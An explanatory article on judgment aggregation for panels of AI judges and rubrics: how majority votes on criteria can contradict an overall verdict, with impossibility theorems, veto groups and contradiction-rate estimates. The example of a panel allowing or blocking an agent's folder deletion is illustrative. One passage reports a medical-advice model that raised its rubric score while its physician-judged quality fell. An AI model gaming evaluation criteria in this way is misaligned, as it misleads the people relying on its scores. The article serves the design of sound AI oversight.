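# Combining the verdicts of several AI judges without contradiction

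## Several judges, several criteria and one verdict

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no answers to connected questions into one set of answers. Legal scholars, philosophers and economists developed it with courts and committees in mind. It now applies to AI because developers often have several AI models grade the same work on several questions and then merge the grades into one decision. The merged answers can contradict each other even when each model's own answers are consistent.

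### AI judges, rubrics and panels

An AI judge is a model that evaluates what another model has written or done. Many are language models that follow written grading instructions. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes three forms of the task: rating one output on its own, checking it against a reference answer, and picking the better of two outputs. A reward model is a more specialised AI judge. Developers train it, usually on examples of which outputs people preferred, to give any output a numerical score, which they then use to train another model.

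A single score doesn't show what was good or bad about an output, which is one reason developers have turned to rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs. Some rubrics ask for a score on each of several dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy. Others break quality into "atomic" criteria, each a statement that the output either satisfies or does not. Atomic criteria fit the theory of judgment aggregation best, because judgments in that theory are either yes or no, with no degrees of confidence.

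A panel is a set of AI judges whose evaluations a developer combines. Verga and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed it as an alternative to using one large model, most often OpenAI's GPT-4, to do all the grading, which was the usual practice at the time. Using one large model was expensive, and models tend to favour their own outputs. The proposed panel had three smaller models from different companies: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model graded alone, and the researchers then combined the grades. They used a vote for grades of "correct" or "incorrect", but averaged scores from 1 to 5 because three judges often failed to produce a clear majority on that scale.

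On one set of factual questions, the panel agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-4 did. Its Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by luck and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.763, against 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel also cost seven to eight times less to run. Part of the gap in kappa was due to GPT-4's instructions, since its score rose to 0.725 once the researchers told it not to "overthink". On another set of questions, Haiku, one of the panel's members, did marginally better alone than the panel did. Extra judges add less accuracy when they make the same mistakes, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine leading models supplied only about as much information as two independent votes.

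### Who answers which question

Verga and colleagues had their panel vote on a single question, whether an answer was correct. Three judges who vote yes or no on one question always produce a majority, and with only one verdict there is nothing to contradict. When a panel works through a rubric with several criteria, its verdicts can contradict each other, depending on how the developer divides up the questions.

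In one layout, every judge answers every criterion. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026), a statistical study of panels, defines an "LLM jury" as judges that share one rubric but run on different underlying models. Several recent benchmarks use this layout. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) presents 820 reasoning problems, 528 of which have their own rubrics, with a median of six criteria. Five AI judges scored the whole set. In the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), three judges each pass or fail every assertion about an answer, and the majority decides. Its two most similar judges disagreed on 11.1% of assertions and the two least similar on 22.1%, largely because some judges are stricter than others.

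In the other layout, each judge grades one criterion. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, recommends grading each dimension of a task with a separate, isolated AI judge rather than using one judge for all of them. The developer then needs a decision rule, which is an explicit rule for turning the grades on each criterion into an overall verdict. The guide lists the common choices: every grader must pass the work, the weighted scores must reach a threshold, or a mix of the two.

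If each criterion has its own specialist judge, there is one answer per criterion, and the decision rule turns those answers into a verdict. There are no majorities that could contradict each other, as there can be in the first layout, where every judge answers every question.

### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent panel

Suppose an AI agent working on someone's computer proposes an action, say deleting a folder, and a panel of three AI judges must allow or block it. There are two criteria:

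- p: the user authorised the action.
- q: the action can be undone.

The decision rule is to allow the action if p and q are both true, and otherwise to block it. Each judge evaluates both criteria and then applies the rule.

| | Authorised? (p) | Can be undone? (q) | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | allow |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | block |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | block |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **block** |

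Two of the three judges find that the user authorised the action, two find that it can be undone, and two would block it. Together, these majority verdicts violate the decision rule, which forbids blocking an action that is both authorised and reversible.

Theorists call the criteria in this table premises and the overall verdict the conclusion. The agenda is the set of propositions on which the panel must take a position, here p, q, "allow" and the negation of each. The three judges' rows make up the profile. The bottom row is the result of issue-by-issue majority, a separate majority vote in each column.

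Each judge applies the rule correctly. Judge 1 accepts both criteria and allows the action, while Judges 2 and 3 each find one criterion unmet and block it. The contradiction appears only in the bottom row. It arises because Judges 1 and 2 form the majority for p, while Judges 1 and 3 form the majority for q. Only Judge 1 accepts both criteria, which the rule requires for allowing the action.

The judges can reason soundly and still be wrong about the facts. Judges 1 and 2 disagree about whether the action can be undone, so one of them is mistaken. But none of the judges made a logical error, so checking their logic would not change the table. Three judges who apply the rule properly can fill in the table in 64 ways, and six of those produce the contradiction, so this case is not a fluke. The count doesn't show how often the contradiction occurs in practice, because that depends on how real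 judges disagree.

Suppose the developer uses two of the same three judges as specialists, assigning one to authorisation and the other to reversibility. Of the six possible assignments, three allow the action and three block it. For example, the action goes ahead if Judge 1 rules on authorisation and Judge 3 on reversibility, but if they swap criteria, the panel blocks it. The record is always consistent, but the outcome depends on which judge rules on which criterion.

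Real systems already use questions much like p and q. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check on the company's coding agent that aims to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. When Anthropic studied sessions that its safety systems had flagged, it had a model rate each one on the severity of the harm, from a fully reversible local change to irreversible damage across a company, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Anthropic describes a single classifier doing the blocking, so the three-judge panel is still hypothetical, though close to current practice.

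### From appeal courts to groups in general

The modern study of the problem began with courts. *Unpacking the Court* (Kornhauser and Sager, 1986) criticized legal theory for treating judging as a solitary act, when appeal judges nearly always sit in panels. The paper distinguished judgments from preferences. Two people can prefer different foods without contradicting each other, but if one thinks meat is healthier than fish and the other thinks the reverse, at least one of them is wrong. On Kornhauser and Sager's account, a court combines judgments and aims to reach the right answer.

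Near the end of the article they consider a criminal appeal. The defendant argues that the police coerced his confession and that the court selected the jury improperly. Either ground would be enough to reverse the conviction. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. If the court votes ground by ground, each ground fails by two votes to one and the conviction stands. Yet two of the three judges believe the trial was unfair, and each would have reversed the conviction if deciding alone. This is the reverse of the authorisation example, with "or" in the decision rule instead of "and".

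Kornhauser and Sager called the outcome of the ground-by-ground vote paradoxical, and saw arguments for and against this way of voting. It seems harsh to keep a man in prison because two judges who agree that his trial was defective cannot agree on why. But a court that requires a majority for a particular ground can more easily treat similar cases alike. Kornhauser later named the problem the "doctrinal paradox", after the legal doctrine that links the issues to the result.

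The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in 2001 that the problem does not depend on courts or legal doctrine. List and Pettit (2002) set out the general case in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Any group that wants its decisions to follow from reasons can run into the problem, and they called this wider version the discursive dilemma. Their best-known illustration is a breach-of-contract case from a 1993 article by Kornhauser and Sager. It has the same pattern as the table above, since the court must decide whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant breached it, and whether the defendant is therefore liable.

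In a second, more extreme example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety device. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the device would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so every condition has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. Similarly, a panel of three AI judges could find by majority that an action meets each of three requirements, even though every judge would block it.

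The questions can come up at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and faces a vote in September on whether to cut spending elsewhere. The earlier votes constrain the later one, whatever the September majority wants. A panel that judges an agent's work step by step is in a similar position if its rulings on early steps have consequences for later steps.

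List and Pettit argue that a group has to choose between responsiveness and rationality. It can let the members' votes settle every question and risk contradicting itself, or it can guarantee a consistent set of answers and sometimes overrule a majority. Their impossibility theorem extends the problem from majority voting to a broad class of rules. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces earlier versions of the problem to Vacca in 1922 and Guilbaud in 1952.

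### Why a contradiction matters to a developer

The most visible damage is to explanations. Developers use rubrics partly so that people can see why a system reached its verdict. If the log for the folder deletion reads "authorised: yes; reversible: yes; blocked", the stated reasons support the opposite decision, and a person reviewing the log cannot tell which criterion failed. According to Anthropic, its coding agent usually responds to a block by finding a safer route or asking the user for permission. An agent that received this panel's majority answers would have no reason to do either, since according to those answers it already has permission and the action is already safe.

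In training, the contradiction becomes a conflict between rewards. A developer might reward a model for each criterion that the majority finds satisfied and also for a favourable overall verdict. For the folder deletion, the rewards for the two criteria would reinforce the action, while the reward for the overall verdict would discourage it. The net effect depends on the weights, which the developer may have set for other reasons.

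There is good evidence that the way criteria are combined can change what a model learns, but it comes from a setting with one judge and many criteria, where majorities cannot clash. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers trained a small language model to give medical advice. The reward was the usual weighted sum of satisfied criteria, so a model could miss the one decision that matters and make up the points on easier criteria. The model's score on the kind of rubric it trained on rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate physician-written criteria, kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

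The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met all of its criteria. That change alone recovered a third of the loss. Their full method, which also rewrote each group as a single description with conditions that void it, raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8. This is still far below the untrained model's score, so the rule for combining criteria was a large part of the problem but not all of it. Most work on rubrics has gone into writing better criteria rather than improving how they are combined.

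A developer can also settle the outcome without noticing there was a choice. Given the three judges' answers, one programmer might count the votes in the last column and block the deletion. Another might count the votes on each criterion, apply the decision rule to the results and allow the deletion. The first procedure is conclusion-based and the second is premise-based, but the documentation could describe either as "majority vote of three judges".

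Even a carefully documented panel may combine its judges' scores differently from one case to the next. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of legal consultation, uses three AI judges and takes the median of their scores. When the model under test comes from the same company as one of the judges, the benchmark drops that judge and takes the mean of the other two. This openly stated rule is a sensible precaution against favouritism, but it makes the scoring formula depend on who built the model. If two judges give an answer 1 and the third gives it 0, the median is 1, but if one of the two favourable judges is dropped, the same answer gets 0.5.

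## Checking whether the criteria allow a contradiction

Before running any judges, a developer can find out whether a panel could contradict itself. The answer depends only on the questions and the decision rule, not on which models the developer picks.

### Minimally inconsistent sets

In the folder example, the majority answered "authorised", "can be undone" and "block". Under the decision rule, these three answers can't all be right, but any two of them can. For instance, "block" may be the right answer for an authorised action that can't be undone. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) calls such a set minimally inconsistent: the whole set is inconsistent, but every smaller set drawn from it is consistent. The simplest example has two members, a proposition and its negation.

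If the panel has an odd number of judges and each judge is consistent, issue-by-issue majority voting is guaranteed to give consistent verdicts if and only if no minimally inconsistent set in the agenda has more than two members. The result goes back to Nehring and Puppe (2007), and *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) gives a short proof.

If the majority of a five-judge panel accepts each of two contradictory propositions, at least three judges accepted the first and at least three accepted the second. That makes at least six acceptances from five judges, so at least one judge accepted both and was inconsistent. The same is true for a panel of any size, because any two majorities share at least one judge.

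Three majorities need not have a judge in common. On a panel of three, each judge can accept two of three propositions and leave out a different one, so every proposition gets two votes but nobody accepts all three. This happens in the folder table, where Judge 1 leaves out "block", Judge 2 leaves out "can be undone" and Judge 3 leaves out "authorised". Endriss and colleagues extend the construction to any odd panel and any larger set of propositions, so adding judges never makes an unsafe rubric safe. In the extended version, just under half of the judges leave out only one proposition, just under half leave out only a second, and the last judge accepts both of those but leaves out another.

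Even-numbered panels can also contradict themselves because of ties. *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (Liu and Xia, 2021) gives an example in which the overall verdict copies one criterion, so an odd panel cannot contradict itself. An evenly split panel still does if a tie counts as "yes" on the criterion and "no" on the verdict. A developer could end up with an even panel by accident. DLawBench drops a judge that comes from the same company as the model under test, and the same precaution on a yes-or-no rubric would reduce a panel of three judges to two.

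### Applying the test to a rubric

Some rubrics list unrelated criteria and have no overall verdict. The only minimally inconsistent sets are then each criterion and its negation, so issue-by-issue majority cannot produce a contradiction. The developer needs to check that the criteria really are unrelated. Suppose a rubric's criteria are that an answer is under 100 words, covers every exception and quotes the policy in full, and the policy is long enough that an answer can meet any two of these but not all three. If three judges each accept a different pair, each criterion gets two of the three votes, so the majority accepts all three.

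Even a consistent set of majority answers may be one that hardly anyone gave. List (2002), in *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, cites a study of three related environmental propositions on California's 1990 ballot. Voters passed two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. These results were consistent, but they would have been contradictory if voters had also voted on the combination as a whole.

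A rubric may also include an overall verdict that passes an output if it meets all k criteria and fails it otherwise. Judging every criterion "met" and the overall verdict "fail" then gives a minimally inconsistent set of k + 1 judgments, so the rubric is unsafe if it has two or more criteria.

Safety rubrics often list violations instead, and fail an output that commits any of them. This is the same rule, since an output with no violations meets every criterion. For each violation, a majority of judges can find that the output did not commit it, even though most judges would fail the output because they each found some violation, as in Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal.

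*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* restates the test in a form that helps to locate the trouble. The developer writes the decision rule as a list of "or" statements that must all hold. Majority voting is safe exactly when some version of the list has no statement with more than two parts. The folder rule becomes:

- block, or the user authorised the action;
- block, or the action can be undone;
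- allow, or the user did not authorise the action, or the action cannot be undone.

Only the last statement has three parts. Without it, the two criteria are still necessary for allowing an action but no longer sufficient, and the panel cannot contradict itself. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (De Haan, 2018) illustrates the same difference with two office rules. "If we use either software tool, we must buy the package" splits into two-part statements, while "if we hire both researchers, we must rent another office" does not. Under the weaker rule, however, the panel could still block an action that meets both criteria, and the log would contain no explanation.

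A more lenient rubric might pass an output that meets most of its criteria. Suppose five judges assess three criteria under this rule.

| | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | met | met | met | pass |
| Judge 2 | met | met | met | pass |
| Judge 3 | met | not met | not met | fail |
| Judge 4 | not met | met | not met | fail |
| Judge 5 | not met | not met | met | fail |
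| **Majority** | **met** | **met** | **met** | **fail** |

Every criterion passes by three votes to two, but the output fails by the same margin. Meeting any two criteria should be enough for a pass, so "criterion 1 met", "criterion 2 met" and "fail" form a minimally inconsistent set of three. Political scientists call this the Ostrogorski paradox, in which a party wins an election although most voters side with its opponent on each issue.

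A panel needs at least five judges to produce this table. With five judges, each of the three criteria needs three "met" marks to pass, which makes nine in all. The two judges who pass the output give six, and the three who fail it can give only one each. With three judges, the criteria would need six marks, but the judges could give at most five. A panel of three can still produce a milder version, in which two of the three criteria pass and the output fails.

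Weighted scores with a pass mark can also produce contradictions. If every combination of answers to the criteria is possible, a contradiction can arise under any decision rule whose verdict depends on two or more criteria. This is because each two-part "or" statement can tie the verdict to only one criterion, and a complete rule made only of such statements has to match or reverse the answer to a single criterion.

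The exceptions are rubrics whose criteria overlap. Endriss and colleagues give the example of an agenda containing only "p" and "p and q", which is safe because the second implies the first. A severity scale works the same way. If the criteria are "harm is at most moderate" and "harm is at most minor", an output that meets the second also meets the first, so "all criteria met" means the same as meeting the second. Most rubrics that have judges vote on both the criteria and an overall verdict lack this overlap and fail the test.

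### How often contradictions occur

A contradiction that is possible may still be rare. In the folder example, six of the 64 tables were contradictory. If each judge is equally likely to give any of the four consistent rows of answers, a contradiction occurs 9.4% of the time.

The contradiction rate rises towards 25% as the panel grows. In a large panel, each criterion passes half the time, independently of the other, so both pass a quarter of the time. But only about a quarter of the judges accept both criteria, so the panel almost always votes to block. Nearly every case in which both criteria pass is therefore a contradiction.

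Real judges don't answer at random. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (List, 2005) models other patterns of answers, and the 2002 version of the paper gives worked figures. In the model, the probability of giving each row is the same for every judge, and the judges answer independently. The table shows how often the panel contradicts itself when the rule is "allow only if both criteria are met".

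| Chance that a judge accepts both / only the first / only the second / neither | 3 judges | 11 judges | 31 judges | 501 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 25 / 25 / 25% | 9.4% | 21.6% | 24.9% | 25.0% |
| 30 / 25 / 25 / 20% | 11.3% | 32.1% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 49 / 20 / 20 / 11% | 11.8% | 35.7% | 51.8% | 67.3% |
| 51 / 20 / 20 / 9% | 12.2% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 32.7% |
| 55 / 20 / 20 / 5% | 13.2% | 29.9% | 28.4% | 1.2% |
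| 33 / 33 / 33 / 1% | 21.6% | 61.9% | 91.0% | almost 100% |

In very large panels, small differences between judges' tendencies can greatly change the contradiction rate. The rows that start with 49% and 51% have similar rates with three judges, but as the panel grows, the first rate approaches 100% and the second approaches zero. Few developers will run 501 judges, so the left-hand columns matter more in practice. With three judges, the rate is six times the product of the first three chances and cannot exceed 22.2%.

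That ceiling applies to two criteria. With more criteria, contradiction can be much more likely, even with good judges. Suppose an output meets all k criteria, and each judge is right about each criterion with probability r, with all errors independent. If r is above one half, a large panel will almost certainly pass the output on every criterion. But a judge passes the output overall only if it is right about all k criteria, which has probability r^k. If r^k is below one half, most judges on a large panel will almost certainly fail the output overall, contradicting the panel's verdicts on the individual criteria.

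List proved this for any number of criteria. With two criteria, contradictions become near-certain in large panels if r is between 0.5 and 0.707. The upper limit rises to 0.891 for six criteria, which is the median number in the GIM benchmark's rubrics, and to 0.933 for ten. A judge that is right on each criterion 90% of the time falls below the limit for ten criteria, since it gets all ten right only 35% of the time.

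The same assumptions also give high contradiction rates for small panels. With three judges who are each right 90% of the time, an output that meets both of two criteria produces a contradiction about 4% of the time. If there are ten criteria and the output meets them all, the rate is 47%. Raising the judges' accuracy to 95%, which is above the large-panel limit, only lowers that rate to 28%.

These contradictions occur mainly with good outputs. Under "all criteria met", the panel can contradict itself only if every criterion passes by majority. If the output actually fails one of the ten criteria, this requires a majority of the three 90% judges to get that criterion wrong, so contradictions occur for at most 2.8% of such outputs. A developer who sees frequent contradictions under this rule may therefore have mostly acceptable outputs, with each judge finding a different fault. The accuracy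 of the final verdict in these cases depends on the procedure for combining the votes.

All these figures are based on the assumption that errors are independent, and they are probably too high for many real panels. List points out that the contradictions disappear if a judge is right about one criterion exactly when it is right about the other. A judge that forms one general impression of an answer and marks every criterion to match would come close to this. Judges that make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine models often did, also tend to give matching rows of verdicts.

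Liu and Xia allow for some of this dependence. In their model, an adversary assigns each judge a set of probabilities from a fixed menu, so the judges' underlying tendencies can be related in any way, and only the remaining noise is independent. Their result covers any number of criteria, any decision rule and any voting threshold. If every row of answers has some chance of occurring, then as the panel grows, the worst-case contradiction rate is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of judges, or stays above some fixed level. The square-root case arises only when the verdict copies or reverses a single criterion, so when the verdict depends on several criteria, contradictions either disappear quickly or persist. The theorem doesn't give the level at which they persist, so it can't replace a calculation for a particular panel.

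For "most criteria met", the rate of contradictions depends heavily on which version of the paradox is counted. Three judges can mark three criteria in 512 ways, and 72 of these produce a contradiction, or 14.1% if all 512 are equally likely. None of the 72 is the strict version shown in the five-judge table, where the result on every criterion goes against the verdict. *On the Probability of the Ostrogorski Paradox* found that the strict version never reaches 2% in large electorates with three issues and is almost absent with four. A developer who looked only for the strict version would miss most of the contradictions.

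Liu and Xia observed in 2021 that there was little evidence on how often the problem occurs in practice, partly because bodies such as courts decide few cases and keep their deliberations private. Developers of AI panels can count the contradictions directly if they store each judge's answer to each criterion.

### Checking large sets of rules

For simple rules like those above, a developer can find the offending set by reading the rubric. This is harder for a long policy with many conditions and exceptions. Endriss and colleagues proved that checking an arbitrary agenda is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class of problems one level above NP. Even the hardest problems in NP have no known efficient general method. The difficulty comes from two nested searches. A program has to consider every inconsistent set of propositions and, for each one, look for an inconsistent subset of at most two members.

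This is a worst-case result, and Endriss and colleagues suggest that existing logic solvers could handle many actual cases. De Haan argues that much of the hardness in judgment aggregation comes from using a language that can express any logical rule, when most applications need far less. Limiting a policy to two-part statements removes the need for a check, but it rules out "allow if all criteria are met".

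A program can check a rubric of moderate size by brute force. It only has to try panels of three, because panel size doesn't affect the result of the test. The program lists every consistent row of answers, takes the majority answer on each item for every combination of three rows, and looks for a result that is not on the list. Ten yes-or-no criteria and an overall verdict give at most 1,024 rows and about 178 million combinations of three, which an ordinary computer can handle. Twenty criteria give over a million rows and about 190 million billion combinations, so the developer would need a solver or a simpler policy.

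## What no rule for combining judges can do

If a rubric allows majority votes to contradict each other, a developer might try a different voting rule, such as a two-thirds majority or unanimity. List and Pettit's 2002 theorem rules out a whole class of these alternatives.

### The theorem

The panel has n judges, with n at least 2. The agenda contains p, q, "p and q" and its negation. In the folder example, "allow" means the same as "p and q", and "block" means the same as "not both". Judge i accepts the set of propositions Jᵢ. A rule F takes the profile (J₁, …, Jₙ) and returns J, the set of propositions that the panel accepts. The theorem puts four conditions on F.

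| Condition | In plain words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The rule gives a result for every profile of complete and consistent judges | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) exists for all complete and consistent J₁, …, Jₙ |
| Anonymity | Judges count equally, so swapping two judges' rows changes nothing | F(J₁, …, Jₙ) = F(J_σ(1), …, J_σ(n)) for every reordering σ |
| Systematicity | One formula turns the judges' answers on a proposition into the panel's answer, and the formula is the same for every proposition | For some f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, every φ is in J exactly when f(d₁, …, dₙ) = 1, where dᵢ is 1 if judge i accepts φ and 0 if not |
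| Collective rationality | The panel answers every question and never contradicts itself | J is consistent and, for every φ in the agenda, contains φ or not-φ |

Systematicity requires the panel's answer on a proposition to depend only on the judges' answers to that proposition, which is the issue-by-issue condition. It also requires the panel to treat all propositions alike, including a proposition and its negation.

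List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all four conditions. Majority voting, a two-thirds threshold, a unanimity requirement and even a rule that sides with the minority all meet the first three, so each must sometimes fail the fourth. Assuming that every judge is consistent makes the theorem stronger, because it shows that no rule can meet the conditions even when it doesn't have to handle inconsistent judges. The theorem also holds if the decision rule uses "or" or "if … then" in place of "and".

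### The proof

Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters. If two propositions have the same number of supporters, the panel must accept both or reject both. The proof constructs a profile in which this is impossible.

In a panel of n judges, where n is odd and at least three, judges 1, 2 and 3 could answer as they did about the folder. The number of remaining judges, n − 3, is even, so half of them could accept both p and q while the other half reject both.

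| | p | q | Allow | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Half of the rest | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The other half | no | no | no | yes |
| **Supporters** | **(n + 1)/2** | **(n + 1)/2** | **(n − 1)/2** | **(n + 1)/2** |

Since p, q and "block" have equal support, the panel accepts all three or rejects all three. Accepting all three is contradictory, because p and q together require "allow". Rejecting all three is also contradictory, because a panel that rejects "block" must accept "allow" to be complete, and "allow" implies p.

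With five judges, the four columns have 3, 3, 2 and 3 supporters. A threshold of three votes gives the familiar contradiction. With a threshold of four, the panel accepts nothing and so has no verdict. With a threshold of two, it accepts everything, including both "allow" and "block".

An even panel can split so that half the judges accept both criteria and the other half reject both. "Allow" and "block" then have n/2 supporters each, so the panel must accept both verdicts or neither. A developer could avoid this tie by adding a judge, but the odd case shows that avoiding ties isn't enough.

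### Veto groups

Systematicity is the condition a developer has most reason to question. A safety team, for example, may want strong support before it allows an action but only weak support before it blocks one. List and Pettit called systematicity demanding. Later theorists kept the issue-by-issue condition but let the formula vary between propositions and let some judges count for more than others.

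For the rubric "allow only if both criteria are met", this permits a few more rules. Nehama (2018), in *Approximate Judgement Aggregation*, lists every issue-by-issue rule that never contradicts itself on this agenda. Under some of them the panel never accepts one of the criteria, and so never allows anything. Under the others there is a fixed group of judges, and the panel accepts p, q or "allow" exactly when every member of the group accepts it. Theorists call such a group an oligarchy, though "veto group" is more descriptive. (The list includes an empty group, whose rule accepts everything.)

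A veto group is consistent because its members all accept "allow" exactly when they all accept p and all accept q. The judges still count equally if the group is the whole panel. In the folder example, Judge 3 would then veto p and Judge 2 would veto q, and the log would read "not authorised; cannot be undone; blocked". This log is coherent, but on each criterion the panel's verdict matches one judge's and contradicts the other two.

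Whole-panel vetoes also reject many good outputs. Suppose three judges each assess two criteria and are right about each criterion 90% of the time, with independent errors. The panel allows an action that meets both criteria only if all six answers are right, so it blocks 47% of such actions. It allows fewer than one in a thousand actions that fail one criterion. That may be a good tradeoff for a check on irreversible actions, but it would be a poor one for grading ordinary answers.

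Dietrich and List (2013) proved in *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* that, for agendas like this one, every consistent issue-by-issue rule gives at least one judge a veto. Even if eight of nine judges submit identical rows, the ninth can in some cases stop the panel from adopting that row.

### Dictators

Veto groups no longer prevent contradictions when the rubric is slightly more complex. Suppose an output passes if it meets at least two of three criteria, and two judges hold vetoes. Judge 1 marks criteria 1 and 2 as met, Judge 2 marks criteria 2 and 3, and everyone else agrees with Judge 1. Every judge would pass the output, so the panel passes it. But the two veto holders agree only on criterion 2, so the panel finds just one criterion met, which means the output should fail.

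To rule out such results, theorists require the panel to adopt any row that all the judges submit. Together with the issue-by-issue condition, this means the panel must accept any proposition that every judge accepts, including "pass" in this example. The panel can then be consistent only if the veto group has a single member, a dictator whose row the panel always copies.

The general result depends on how the propositions are connected. One proposition conditionally entails another if the first, together with some other propositions from the agenda, implies the second. For "at least two of three", "criterion 1 is met" entails "criterion 2 is not met", given that the output fails. "Criterion 1 is not met" entails "criterion 2 is met", given that the output passes. An agenda is "totally blocked", or path-connected, if chains of such entailments lead from every proposition to every other. The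 "two of three" rubric has this property. "Allow only if both criteria are met" does not, because no chain leads from an unmet criterion back to a met one, which leaves room for vetoes.

Only dictatorships meet the issue-by-issue and unanimity requirements while always giving complete and consistent results if the agenda has two properties: it is totally blocked, and it contains a minimally inconsistent set that becomes consistent when two of its members are negated. If an agenda lacks either property, other rules also meet these requirements. Dietrich and List proved the impossibility half of this result in 2007, and Dokow and Holzman proved the full result in 2010. Both proofs built on a theorem by Nehring and Puppe, which doesn't need the second property but assumes that extra support never turns acceptance into rejection.

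List sketches why a single judge ends up in control. A set of judges is "winning" for a proposition if the panel accepts the proposition when all its members support it and everyone else rejects it. Because of the chains of entailment, the same sets are winning for every proposition. The judges common to two winning sets must also form a winning set, as a profile with the pattern of the folder table shows. In that table, support from Judges 1 and 2 is enough for p and support from Judges 1 and 3 is enough for q, so consistency would require Judge 1's support alone to be enough for "allow". Repeating this step gives smaller winning sets until one judge belongs to all of them. That judge alone must be a winning set, since otherwise the other judges together would form a winning set that excludes that judge.

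Ordinary policies can have this structure. An agent's developer might want to allow an action if it meets both criteria, refuse it if it meets neither, and ask the user otherwise. If the judges vote on p, q, "allow" and "refuse", the agenda is totally blocked and has the further property. A rule that was only overcautious for a two-way decision therefore becomes inconsistent once asking the user is a third option. Arrow's theorem about rankings, which applies when judges compare outputs in pairs, has the same form.

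Asking the judges for probabilities doesn't automatically help. *Aggregating Credences into Beliefs* (2023) identifies the agendas that leave only oligarchies as ways to turn members' probabilities into a group's yes-or-no beliefs. These are again the path-connected agendas with the further property.

### Can a rule be consistent almost all the time?

These theorems exclude a rule even if it contradicts itself on only one profile in a million. Most developers could accept a rule that fails so rarely, and perhaps there is a sensible one that is neither a veto group nor a dictatorship.

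Nehama tested this idea for rubrics that require every criterion. Let ε be the share of profiles on which a rule contradicts itself, and let the distance between two rules be the share on which their results differ. Nehama proved that an issue-by-issue rule for n judges and m criteria is within a distance of 5m(n²ε)^(1/(m² + m − 1)) of a rule that never contradicts itself. As ε approaches zero, the rule must approach either a veto group or a rule that never accepts a particular criterion.

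The formula is of little use for small panels. For two criteria, the distance is 10(n²ε)^(1/5), and since no distance can exceed 1, any higher value is uninformative. Nine judges can fill in the table in 262,144 ways. Even if only one of those produced a contradiction, the formula would give a distance of about 2. With three judges and two criteria, a developer can use brute force instead of the theorem. Each proposition has 256 possible formulas, and a program can check all 16.8 million combinations.

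Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) removed the dependence on panel size in *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*. For any chosen distance, a rule with a low enough contradiction rate must be within that distance of a veto group or a constant answer, and the threshold is the same for panels of every size. Their basic theorem uses the same formula for both criteria and the verdict. An extension allows three different formulas and also covers judges who say "yes" more or less than half the time.

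*Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates* (Alekseev and Filmus, 2025) extended the result to every yes-or-no agenda. Its general proof guarantees closeness only when the contradiction rate is below an extremely small threshold, which shrinks like a tower of repeated exponentials as the required distance falls. The theorem settles the question in principle, but a developer can't use it to determine whether a five-judge panel could get its contradiction rate down to, say, 1%.

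Alekseev and Filmus also discuss a rule that looks fairer than it is. If at most 60% of judges accept a proposition, the panel accepts it only if Judges 1 and 2 both do. If more than 60% accept it, the support of either is enough. The rule looks fair because the same formula applies to every proposition and every judge's vote counts towards the 60%. Suppose a large panel votes on p, q and "block", with each judge choosing a consistent set of verdicts at random. About half the judges will accept each criterion and about three-quarters will accept "block", so either Judge 1 or Judge 2 alone can veto a criterion or block the action. The rule's verdicts are almost never contradictory because in practice these two judges form a veto group.

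The newest result of this kind, in *Classification aggregation* (Filmus, 2026), covers judges who sort outputs into categories and must use every category at least once, as when they label five answers good, fair or poor. Suppose a panel combines the labels separately for each answer and still nearly always uses every category. The panel must then either give some answer the same label almost every time or nearly copy one judge, possibly with the labels switched around.

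### Do real panels resemble the assumed ones?

All these approximate results assume that each judge draws a row of answers independently from the same distribution. In Nehama's version, every consistent row is equally likely, an assumption he calls "certainly unrealistic". Under that assumption, two judges would disagree about any given criterion half the time. The judges in the Office Comprehension Benchmark disagreed far less often, and Kohli's nine models often made the same mistakes.

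Nehama points out that part of the result still holds under other distributions. If every profile has at least a tenth of its probability in the uniform model, a rule's contradiction rate is at least a tenth of its uniform rate. But when judges share most of their mistakes, the mixed profiles that produce contradictions can have far less than a tenth of their uniform probability. No theorem could cover every distribution, because any rule looks consistent if the profiles that lead it to contradictions never occur.

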